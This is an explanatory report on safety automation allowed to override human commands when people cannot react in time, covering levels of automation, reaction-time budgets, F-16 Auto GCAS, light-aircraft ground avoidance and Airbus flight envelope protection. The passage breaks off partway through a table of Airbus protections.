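# Automation given authority to override humans because people react too slowly

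## Review, override and the time a person needs to react

Some safety systems are allowed to override a human command, or act without one, because a person could not respond in time. The F-16 fighter has a system that steers the aircraft away from the ground when it is about to crash. Flight computers on Airbus airliners keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load, even when the pilot pulls the stick further. Many cars brake by themselves when a collision is close. Engineers gave each system control over a narrow emergency and left people in charge of everything else. The record of these systems is relevant to the newer question of whether AI that outperforms people will lead hospitals, armed forces and others to drop the human check on life-critical decisions.

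A common rule of thumb for AI, by contrast, is that higher stakes call for firmer human control. The consultancy Inteq Group, in advice on AI agents, holds that decisions with severe consequences call for human judgment however well the software performs, because the harm from a rare error outweighs the value of routine speed. An article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, similarly quotes John Havens, who works on the ethics of technology, as saying that it "has to be humans delegating first". But when a jet is diving at the ground, the computer has the authority to take over from the pilot, even though the stakes are very high. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, says in the same article that he would not demand meaningful human control in everything. The disagreement is partly about time, because a person in charge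 can protect others only if there is time to act, and there may not be enough even when the stakes are high.

### What happens if the person does nothing

In a review, a person checks a machine's decision before it takes effect. In a machine override, the machine acts against a person's command, or without one, and the action takes effect at once. A manual override lets a person cancel or overpower the machine's action, for example by pressing a disconnect button or pushing harder on the controls.

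Machine override is easy to confuse with the removal of review. An override takes control from a pilot or driver, usually for a few seconds, and then returns it. Removing review eliminates a check that a person used to make on every decision, and can happen without any conflict over the controls. A hospital that stops asking doctors to confirm a program's reading of a scan has removed review, although there was time for a doctor to check it. Automatic emergency braking never had a review step, because no driver could have approved the braking in time.

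In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation that helps to classify such arrangements. At level one the person does everything. At levels two to four the computer lists options, narrows them down and then recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level seven upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another.

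Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used these stages to compare aircraft systems in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005). The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) compares the aircraft's position with a terrain database and sounds an alarm. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which guards against mid-air collisions, also selects a climb or a descent, but the pilot has to fly it. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on combat aircraft both selects and flies the escape manoeuvre.

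In practice, the arrangements differ in what happens when the person does not respond. If a pilot ignores a warning or advice, the aircraft carries on towards the danger. Under a veto arrangement, the machine acts unless the person objects. When a machine can act without permission, it starts the manoeuvre before anyone can object, and a manual override can only cut it short.

Advice also fails when people receive conflicting advice. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to descend and another to climb. The first crew complied, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) counts the rigid TCAS logic as one factor in the accident, because it can perform poorly when behaviour departs from its built-in assumptions. Pilot procedures now give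 a TCAS instruction priority over the controller's, so the pilot still moves the controls but has less room for judgment than the word "advice" suggests.

A person can also have a right to veto but too little time to use it. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, points out that automatic emergency braking is over within a few seconds. Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect the driver to watch the braking, judge it wrong, decide to intervene and do so in that time, so a car with a manual override may still, in practice, brake without the driver's permission.

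### The time budget

A person must detect a danger, decide what to do and start doing it before the last moment when recovery is still possible. The time left until that moment is the available reaction time. It is shorter than the time to impact because the recovery itself takes time. If an aircraft is six seconds from hitting a hillside and needs four seconds to pull clear, its pilot has two seconds to react.

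Inagaki's 2005 lecture gives the time at which several systems raise the alarm:

| Alert | Part played by the machine | Time before the predicted collision |
|---|---|---|
| EGPWS caution | Warns | 40–60 seconds |
| EGPWS warning | Warns | 20–30 seconds |
| TCAS advisory | Selects a climb or descent for the pilot to fly | 15–35 seconds |
| Car collision warning | Warns | A few seconds |

Recovering the aircraft can take up much of a twenty-second warning. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki examined how small private aircraft could carry automatic ground avoidance. They converted the alarm thresholds in the standard for ground-warning equipment into available reaction time. In a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, the thresholds give the pilot four to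 nine seconds or more to react before the assumed recovery would leave no clearance above the ground.

The designers of TCAS assumed that a trained crew would respond five seconds after an advisory, but the real delay varies. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses a probability distribution of delays instead. If a civilian pilot is disoriented and unaware of the danger, LeClair and colleagues judge it acceptable for a machine to step in with four to ten seconds of reaction time left, because the flight is already hazardous by then. They base that range on limited flight tests.

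Test pilots work with narrower margins. LeClair and colleagues report that the US Air Force's test community treats a dive with more than eight seconds of reaction time as routine. The risk rises substantially only when the margin falls below four seconds, which counts as medium risk. Anything under 2.5 seconds is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, test teams no longer rely on the pilot, and the aircraft must have a well-tested automatic recovery system. These thresholds apply to alert crews flying planned manoeuvres, and nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities attached to them. A private pilot caught by surprise in cloud would need more time.

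Drivers have the least time to react and, as Inagaki observes, the least training. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres each second and needs roughly 48 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road. If a warning sounds two seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, the obstacle is about 56 metres away, so the driver must start braking within eight metres, or less than a third of a second. A warning three seconds ahead would leave about 1.3 seconds, which is little time for someone who wasn't looking at the road.

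Reliable automation can leave a person even less time to react. The Future of Life Institute article describes research in which people stopped paying attention to a system that rarely had problems, then struggled to refocus when one occurred. Someone supervising a reliable machine may therefore take longer to detect a danger than a driver who has been steering all along, which is a reason against relying on that supervisor as the last safeguard.

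### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A person short of time can fail to do what the situation requires, or can do something that makes it worse. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give a driving example of each. In the first, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. In the second, the driver is about to change lanes without having noticed a faster car coming up behind. An on-board computer could warn the driver or act itself, but it can also miss a real danger or respond to one that does not exist.

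Their analysis of the braking case is a comparison of probabilities. They assume that the computer's reading of the traffic and its reading of the driver fail independently, and that the alarm and the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them. If the danger is real and the driver has not reacted, then:

chance that automatic braking prevents the crash = chance that the computer recognises the danger × chance that it recognises the driver's inaction

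chance that a warning prevents the crash = the same product × chance that the driver responds to the warning

The additional factor cannot exceed one, so a warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking. False alarms are equally likely under the two designs, but they do more harm with automatic braking. An unneeded warning makes the driver distrust the system, while unneeded braking can cause a rear-end collision.

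The assumption of equal false alarms, if anything, underrates automatic braking, because a computer can make fewer mistakes by collecting data for longer and judging at the last possible moment. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a warning system can't wait that long, since waiting uses up the driver's reaction time. The need to involve a person therefore reduces accuracy as well as taking time. The calculations behind ACAS X also show the value of waiting. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, its best policy can be to hold back the advisory until it is clearer whether the other aircraft will pass above or below.

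Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, had already concluded that it is unwise to insist on human control in every case. The analysis covered supervisory control of large systems and allowed for operators who distrust alarms or misread the situation. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered automation that can hold decision authority when time is critical, and warned that people might not accept it. On this argument, a machine should hold authority when waiting for a person's consent would do more harm than a mistaken action.

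Inagaki and Sheridan do not put a price on either side, but it is easy to add one to their braking model. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are genuine, *r* the chance that a warned driver responds in time, *L* the cost of a crash, and *F* the extra cost of braking for nothing compared with warning for nothing. Automatic braking is the better design when

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

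The left side is the expected loss from drivers who respond too late or not at all, and the right side is the expected loss from mistaken braking. Suppose, with invented figures, that one alarm in five is genuine, a crash is a loss of 100 units and *F* is 4. If 60 percent of drivers respond in time, the expected loss from relying on warnings is 8 units per alarm, against 3.2 for mistaken braking, so the machine should act. If 95 percent respond in time, the loss from relying on warnings falls to 1 unit and a warning is enough. The two cases differ only in the driver's chance of responding in time, which depends heavily on the available reaction time.

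If the machine's mistaken action can itself kill, *F* grows along with *L*, and a shortage of time is no longer enough to justify automatic action. A car that brakes for a shadow usually just jolts its occupants, but a weapon that fires at the wrong aircraft does irreversible harm, so its operators need much stronger evidence that the alarm is genuine before a shortage of time can justify letting it fire automatically.

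Preventing an unsafe lane change is harder because the computer has to infer what the driver intends, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then block the change. Inagaki and Sheridan compare hard protection, under which the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, with soft protection, under which the wheel stiffens but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents more accidents, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer misjudges the traffic. No single threshold for "unsafe" will suit drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk.

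Inagaki and two colleagues tested two kinds of override in a driving simulator in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented accidents that warnings did not. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they were unable or had failed to do, but will resist one that prevents them from doing what they want. Drivers would presumably resist a real system more, because it would sometimes give false alarms.

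Automatic override also faces a legal objection, because the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". A warning complies with that rule because the driver can ignore it. Inagaki concedes in the 2011 paper that automatic action does not fully comply, but replies that human limits leave room for a machine to act on the driver's behalf. That reply is persuasive for the last second before a crash, but much less so when the driver still has time to respond.

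### Accidents prevented and accidents caused

Whether a machine should have authority to override people depends on how often it makes matters worse. LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted intervention. A nuisance activation occurs when a system works as designed but intervenes unnecessarily, for instance by pulling up earlier than the pilot would like. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as an error in the terrain database. Nuisance activations rarely endanger anyone directly, but pilots often ignore or switch off ground-warning systems that are prone to them. An erroneous activation can endanger a flight that was safe, and the risk of accidents caused this way is the system's induced risk.

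The risk ratio puts the benefit and the harm into one number:

risk ratio = (unpreventable accidents + unresolved accidents + induced accidents) ÷ accidents without the system

All three terms in the numerator count accidents that happen with the system installed. Unpreventable accidents are those the system was never meant to stop, such as a crash while it is locked out because the landing gear is down. Unresolved accidents are those it tries but fails to prevent. A ratio below one means the system prevents more accidents than it causes, and a ratio above one means people would be safer without it.

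Aviation authorities internationally accept the risk ratio as a measure of mid-air collision systems. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125) when one of the two aircraft carried it. When both aircraft carried it and both crews followed its advice, the factor was about 62 (a ratio near 0.016). The risk ratio of a system that only advises therefore depends on whether crews follow the advice as well as on the system's own performance.

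As an invented example, suppose a fleet would have 10 accidents over a given period without a safety system. With it, one accident remains that the system could not prevent or failed to resolve, and the system induces another 0.5 on average. The ratio is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.15, which is an excellent result. Now suppose an unforeseen software fault causes 9 more accidents under conditions the tests never covered. The ratio becomes (1 + 0.5 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.05, and the fleet would have been slightly safer without the system. The figure of 0.15 was accurate for the conditions tested. LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight and simulator tests alone can establish the failure rate of a complex system. They call for large numbers of randomised simulations, though these can explore only the conditions that someone has put into the model.

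For the same reason, they propose different limits for different kinds of failure. Adapting the limits that regulators set for TCAS, they would tolerate a failure to avoid the ground up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Erroneous activations that create a risk of collision would be limited to one in 10,000 hours near airports and one in 100,000 hours in cruise. These limits are stricter because an erroneous activation can endanger an aircraft that was safe, whereas a failed rescue leaves the occupants no worse off than they would have been without the system.

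LeClair and colleagues argue that an imperfect system can be worth certifying because of how little the pilot could still do when it intervenes. With a second or two left, an average pilot would often fail, so a machine that fails less often is an improvement even if its failure rate would be intolerable in ordinary equipment. They limit this argument to systems such as TCAS and Auto GCAS, which intervene when catastrophe is already likely, and state that it does not apply to automated systems in general. A machine that makes decisions throughout a normal flight cannot be justified this way, because the people aboard are not already in danger.

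## The F-16 system that pulls the aircraft away from the ground

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground and 24 people died, according to a test engineer quoted in DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Investigators call such a crash controlled flight into terrain, meaning that a working aircraft hit the ground because its pilot was unaware of the danger or could not avoid it. Pilots can black out when hard turns drain blood from the brain, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. These crashes account for about 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent them.

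### Why warnings were not enough

The Air Force first tried to prevent crashes into the ground with alarms. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots cannot respond to an alarm, and conscious pilots often found that the alarms sounded too early and ignored them or switched them off. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011) adds that a pilot may misread a warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly.

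Changing when the alarm sounds could not solve all of this. An earlier alarm goes off more often when nothing is wrong, while a later one leaves less time to react. Neither helps much if the pilot blacks out. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts total incapacitation at 28 seconds, which could use up all the warning time an EGPWS gives.

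Niedober and colleagues describe a Defense Department study from 2005 and 2006 that also found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite the added warnings. It concluded that fighter fleets could meet the department's target for reducing accidents only with Auto GCAS. The study was a business case for the system, which was a reason to stress the weakness of the alternatives. Air Combat Command reports a related analysis by a researcher named Mapes, who estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

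Viola (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, credits terrain displays with cutting the rate of fatal ground collisions in private and other light aviation by about 80 percent. But civil statistics define these collisions differently from military ones, and under the military definition they would be the leading cause of fatal civil accidents, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source software for small aircraft. A display helps only a pilot who is awake and looking at it, and many of the F-16 pilots who died were neither awake nor looking at a display.

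### How the recovery works

Niedober and colleagues trace the automatic alternative back to 1984, when engineers began work on an experimental F-16. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a hillside ahead. A digital terrain map followed in the early 1990s. The Air Force ran out of money for the project in 1996, and Sweden joined as a partner. In Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, NASA's Mark Skoog recalls that fighter pilots were among the early opponents. The project became a priority after 2003, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to reduce accidents, and the operational fleet began receiving the system in 2014.

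The system runs in the background throughout a flight:

1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements, locate the aircraft on that map.
2. The computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.
3. It scans the map around and ahead of the aircraft and reduces the terrain to a profile of its highest points.
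4. It compares the recovery path with the profile. While the path clears the terrain, the system does nothing. When the path touches the profile, the recovery starts.
5. The autopilot rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at about 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times the normal force of gravity.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

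The comparison in step 4 uses the path of a possible recovery instead of the aircraft's present course. A fighter diving at a target is always on course to hit the ground, but it is in no danger as long as a pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier systems used height alone, but in a steep, high-speed dive, a recovery that begins at a fixed altitude may begin too late. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a simpler design that recovers automatically but uses a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan.

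As the aircraft nears the trigger point, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and an audible warning sounds before the system takes over. The pilot can strengthen the recovery by pulling harder, end it at any time, or switch the system off altogether. The first pilot the system saved, in November 2014, was making a steep strafing attack. That pilot joined in the recovery, pulled 7 g and cleared the ground by roughly 1,300 feet more than the automatic manoeuvre would have alone.

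A disoriented pilot who realises that something is wrong can also start the same automatic manoeuvre using the F-16's Pilot Activated Recovery System. The system covers cases in which the pilot has time to act but cannot tell which way to pull.

A disoriented pilot may use the manual override to cancel a recovery that is needed. LeClair and colleagues, who worked on a light-aircraft version, therefore recommend a prominent signal that the system has taken control. They would also keep the warning on display after a disconnection for as long as the terrain remains a threat.

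### Why it waits longer than a pilot would

Auto GCAS starts its recovery when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remain. The designers chose this late trigger after studying how close to the ground pilots are willing to go. In flight tests that began in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated their anxiety, and the engineers used the ratings to tell whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

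The pilots' limit was about 1.5 seconds. Burns loosely describes this as time from impact, but under Niedober and colleagues' definition it is available reaction time.

An alert pilot will therefore normally have pulled up before the system acts. If an F-16 is still heading for the ground with 0.8 seconds left, its pilot has very probably not noticed the danger or cannot respond. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model of automatic braking, the computer had to detect the driver's inaction as well as the danger. Auto GCAS needs no sensor on the pilot to detect inaction, because it waits until after the point at which pilots would normally have pulled up.

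The recovery must also be forceful. A gentle pull-up would have to begin earlier, while a pilot still had room to do better, and would feel like interference. Altunkaya and Özkol express the two requirements, "timely" and "aggressive", as conditions on the manoeuvre:

smallest height above the terrain during the recovery = a preset safety buffer

at least one control input = its maximum permitted value, until the closest point to the terrain

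The recovery began too early if the aircraft clears the ground by more than the buffer, and too late if it clears by less. Altunkaya and Özkol built a new controller to meet these conditions without predicting a path. It uses a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that restricts the commands at each instant so that the aircraft stays within a set of safe states. The controller recovered a simulated F-16 from 849 of 850 randomly chosen dives. The F-16 fleet uses the older method of path prediction.

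Waiting so long leaves little room for error. If an aircraft is losing 200 metres of height per second, a 50-metre error in the terrain map could use up 0.25 seconds of margin. The designers added buffers for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft's recovery. All of these had to fit within the 1.5 seconds, because a larger allowance would have made the system activate before pilots thought it necessary. The late trigger was possible only because engineers could measure the aircraft's position and predict its motion accurately.

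### Why preventing crashes is the lowest priority

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) ranks the design requirements. The system must first do no harm, second not impede the pilot, and third avoid collisions with the ground. Collision avoidance, the system's purpose, comes last because an aircraft spends nearly all its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground. During those hours, a fault has far more chances to kill someone than the system has to save someone.

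According to Altunkaya and Özkol, doing no harm means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the airframe or lead to uncontrollable flight, and that the pilot must be able to intervene. It also means not acting on doubtful data. The FAA VAIL Project gives the example of an aircraft whose sensors may be reporting the wrong attitude (its orientation relative to the horizon). If the aircraft is upside down but the computer registers it as upright, a pull-up sends it into the ground. A system with these priorities therefore does not act when it cannot verify the attitude. It gives up some possible rescues to reduce the risk of causing harm itself.

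The third requirement depends on the second, because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. An unneeded pull-up can also startle or disorient the pilot.

Pulling up can cause a collision with an aircraft above. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed a companion system to prevent mid-air collisions, in which two fighters exchange data and coordinate their escape. It can choose among nine manoeuvres, including one that pushes the nose down. The engineers who combined the two systems had to make sure that neither would avoid one kind of collision by causing the other. Wetsig reports in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that the combined system was ready for use on the F-16 except for a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft. Until a fleet has such a link, Auto GCAS pulls up without checking for other aircraft.

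### Trust among test pilots and engineers

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects only those who leave it on. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms, and they became much more willing to accept the system once they saw that it would not interfere. They also valued its reliability, which they had observed in tests, and the chevrons, which let them anticipate a recovery. The system was also easier to accept because its recovery, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, is what pilots learn to do anyway.

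Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers from the programme and interviewed 12 of them. They asked which of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation was the highest the engineers would accept for this task. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the test pilots chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did. The engineers described their attitude as healthy scepticism. They distrusted the system at first and changed their minds as test data accumulated.

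These answers fit the driving-simulator result of Inagaki and his colleagues, in which people accepted a machine that did what they had failed to do. But the samples are small, and everyone in them had worked on the system or tested it. Ordinary squadron pilots, who have not watched it recover an aircraft hundreds of times, may have less reason to trust it.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively or treat it as a combat tool. The chevrons could encourage this, because they show how much room is left before the system acts. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before Auto GCAS. If they fly lower because of it, some of the benefit is lost, and a system failure is more likely to be fatal.

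### Aircraft and pilots saved

The development programme ended in 2010 after 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and, according to Air Combat Command, no failures. Operational use soon exposed problems that the tests had missed. In 2016, when the system had saved four pilots, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test squadron was still checking fixes for these problems.

The fourth rescue came in May 2016, when a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a hard manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the pilot woke in time to help. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two more blackouts, on 23 January and 16 July 2020, in which the pilots would almost certainly have died without the software.

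Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. It is an undated web page from a company that helped develop the system. The last count with a firm date is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, given by Wetsig for the Air Force Research Laboratory, with the latest confirmed rescue in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Much of the text on the Lockheed Martin page predates the fitting of Auto GCAS to the F-35 in June 2019, but its count of 12 aircraft must date from after July 2020.

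In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, and it has already saved more than 10 people. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS went more than eight years without a controlled flight into terrain, although the significance of that record depends on how many such crashes would otherwise have happened. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98 percent as a design goal that the engineers set based on past accidents.

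The sources agree less on what share of aircraft losses ground collisions cause. Lockheed Martin and Wetsig both cite Air Force data, but Lockheed Martin attributes 26 percent of "aircraft losses" to ground collisions, while Wetsig attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses to them and another 24 percent to mid-air collisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine also gives 24 percent for mid-air collisions, but as a share of "operational losses", and adds that they destroy almost as many F-16s as ground collisions do. That fits 26 percent much better than half. Wetsig's "half" may be the sum of the two kinds of collision, 26 and 24 percent, or the figures may cover different sets of accidents, since none of the three publications defines its total. The share of pilot deaths is the safer figure to use because all three give it as 75 percent.

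### Crashes it did not prevent

Auto GCAS needs electrical power and good navigation data, and an F-16 can lose both when its pilot most needs help. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into rain and thick cloud. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), which draws on the official investigation, part of the electrical system failed 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, and with no warning messages, the pilot lost the inertial navigation system, the horizon lines on the head-up display, radio contact and Auto GCAS.

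The pilot noticed that the main horizon display was wrong and turned to the standby display, which was wrong too. The two displays disagreed and nothing was visible outside, so the pilot could not tell which way was up and could not call for an automatic recovery either. The aircraft came out of the cloud too low and too steep to save. The pilot ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after takeoff, and survived. Investigators did not find the pilot at fault.

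This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that are supposed to be independent. The electrical fault disoriented the pilot and also disabled Auto GCAS, which is meant to save the aircraft when that happens. Keeping Auto GCAS powered would not necessarily have helped, because with false attitude data it could have flown the aircraft into the ground. The system would need both its own power and its own reliable source of attitude data to help in such a case.

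A second F-16 crashed off South Korea on 11 December 2023 after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit and the backup both failed in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). Auto GCAS relies on the same kind of navigation data, so it probably could not have helped there either. Neither crash counts as controlled flight into terrain, because neither aircraft was working properly. An air force can therefore report no such crashes and still lose aircraft whose disoriented pilots had no automatic protection.

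The F-16 in a fatal crash in Michigan on 8 December 2020 probably had no automatic recovery and gave its pilot at most a warning. If so, the crash is not evidence that Auto GCAS failed. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245458* identifies the aircraft as an F-16C Block 30E of the Wisconsin Air National Guard. Block numbers mark successive production versions, and those before Block 40 had analogue flight-control computers that could not run the Auto GCAS software without new hardware. In 2020 Asia Times reported that F-16s from Block 40 onwards had the system and that older ones would receive it within the next couple of years. However, Lockheed Martin expected the Block 30 fleet to start receiving it in 2020, so this aircraft may already have had it.

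### A version for light aircraft

The proposals of LeClair and colleagues, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not adopted as policy, cover small propeller aircraft with two to six seats. These aircraft cannot climb like a fighter, so the software chooses among several escape paths, typically a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. An ordinary autopilot flies the recovery, generally commanding less than 2 g. A ground-avoidance system has to work below 800 feet, but the manual for one common autopilot prohibits using it below that height except on approach.

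The team flew an experimental system on NASA software for 53 flights, a total of 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real fatal accidents, and it rarely intervened without need. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours is far too short a time to demonstrate the failure rates that LeClair and colleagues propose, which run from one in 10 flight hours to one in 100,000:

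| Event | Severity class | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, very low flight over mountains | Minor | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation, cruise at 1,000 feet or more above mountains | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure to clear the terrain | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near airports | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, in cruise | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 |

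The catastrophic event has a looser limit than the hazardous ones partly because a failed rescue leaves nobody worse off. LeClair and colleagues also rely on a concession that regulators have already made to TCAS and its successors. An incorrect instruction from such a system counts as a hazardous failure. The strictest class of small aircraft, whose rules are closest to those for airliners, must keep hazardous failures below one in 10 million flight hours, but the FAA accepts one in 10,000 for collision-warning systems near airports, a thousand times as many. The lightest aircraft already have a limit of one in 100,000, so the same concession raises their limit tenfold near airports and not at all in cruise.

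The limit on failed rescues, one in 1,000 flight hours, is so loose that a system that never rescued anyone would meet it. The FAA's baseline for all fatal accidents in private and other light aviation is 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours, so such a system would fail at most about once in 100,000 hours. The limit comes from a rule about whether TCAS equipment is available and working, so meeting it does not show that rescues succeed.

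LeClair and colleagues have a separate test for that, which compares the system with an average pilot at the same moment. If one flight in 1,000 would hit the ground from the point where the system acts, their argument requires the system to fail less than once in 1,000 attempts from that point. But the formal wording of the proposal is faulty. It requires the system's chance of success to exceed the pilot's chance of disaster, so in this example a system that worked once in 500 attempts would pass.

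The earlier the system acts, the harder it is to show that it does better than the pilot would have. With eight seconds left, a pilot who was merely distracted might well recover. The four to ten seconds that LeClair and colleagues allow in light aircraft are therefore defensible only if the pilot really is disoriented. The case for the F-16 system hardly depends on that assumption, because so little time remains when it acts.

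The limits on erroneous activations also depend on the pilot. One dangerous activation per 100,000 hours in cruise is about the current rate of fatal accidents in light aircraft, so if every such activation were fatal, the system could roughly double the number of fatal accidents. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as proof that a safety system can itself cause accidents. To guard against this, they rely on a separate autopilot, which limits how sharply the aircraft can respond to a bad command, and on the pilot, who can disconnect the system. They rate the pilot's chance of responding correctly as high in clear daylight. In cloud, where pilots are most likely to need the system, the pilot must first check other instruments to find out whether the activation is false.

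*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA's software prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. The study also used the positions that aircraft broadcast on more than 8,000 real flights to calculate when the software would have stepped in. It would have done so unnecessarily on over 30 percent of those flights, especially near airports. Some of these activations would have come during practice landings, and some from errors in the broadcast heights.

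The flights totaled a little over 3,000 hours, so roughly 0.8 flights were affected per hour flown. That is about eight times the loosest nuisance limit that LeClair and colleagues propose, although their limits do not cover landings. Their own test flights had produced few nuisance activations, but 61.3 hours with test crews could not represent the variety of ordinary flying. Hook and colleagues conclude that the software needs further tuning. Without it, many private pilots would probably switch the system off, as F-16 pilots did with their alarms.

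## Airbus flight envelope protection

The computers on an Airbus airliner limit what the pilot can command throughout a normal flight, whereas the F-16's Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds and then returns it to the pilot. The Airbus limits are meant to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope (the safe range of speed, angle and load). Airbus introduced full envelope protection with the A320 in 1988, mainly to prevent loss of control, such as from a stall or excessive roll. Loss of control in flight caused 32 percent of fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2005 and 2025, more than any other category, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

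### What happens to a pilot's command

On older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines carry the pilot's inputs to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, the pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers work out how far each surface should move and send electrical signals to the actuators. The rule that links the stick to the aircraft's response is called a control law. Airbus says that normal law, the one ordinarily in use, remains available after any single system failure.

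The Airbus training manual for the A330 and A340, which the aviation writer James Albright reproduces, explains normal law. The computers treat a backward pull on the stick as a request for a load factor (or, at low speed, a rate of pitch), rather than for a particular angle of the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The load factor is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight, in units of g. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g, which keeps the aircraft on its existing path, and correct for gusts without pilot input. The pilot moves the stick sideways to request a rate of roll. If the pilot banks to 20 degrees and centres the stick, the aircraft stays at 20 degrees. Beyond 33 degrees, it rolls back to 33 when the pilot lets go.

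Since every command passes through the computers, they can also refuse part of it. Normal law has five protections. Some of them disappear in alternate law, the fallback after certain double failures:

| Protection | Limit in normal law | In alternate law |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | A maximum just short of the stall | A stall warning replaces it |
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g (0 to 2 g with flaps or slats extended) | Remains |
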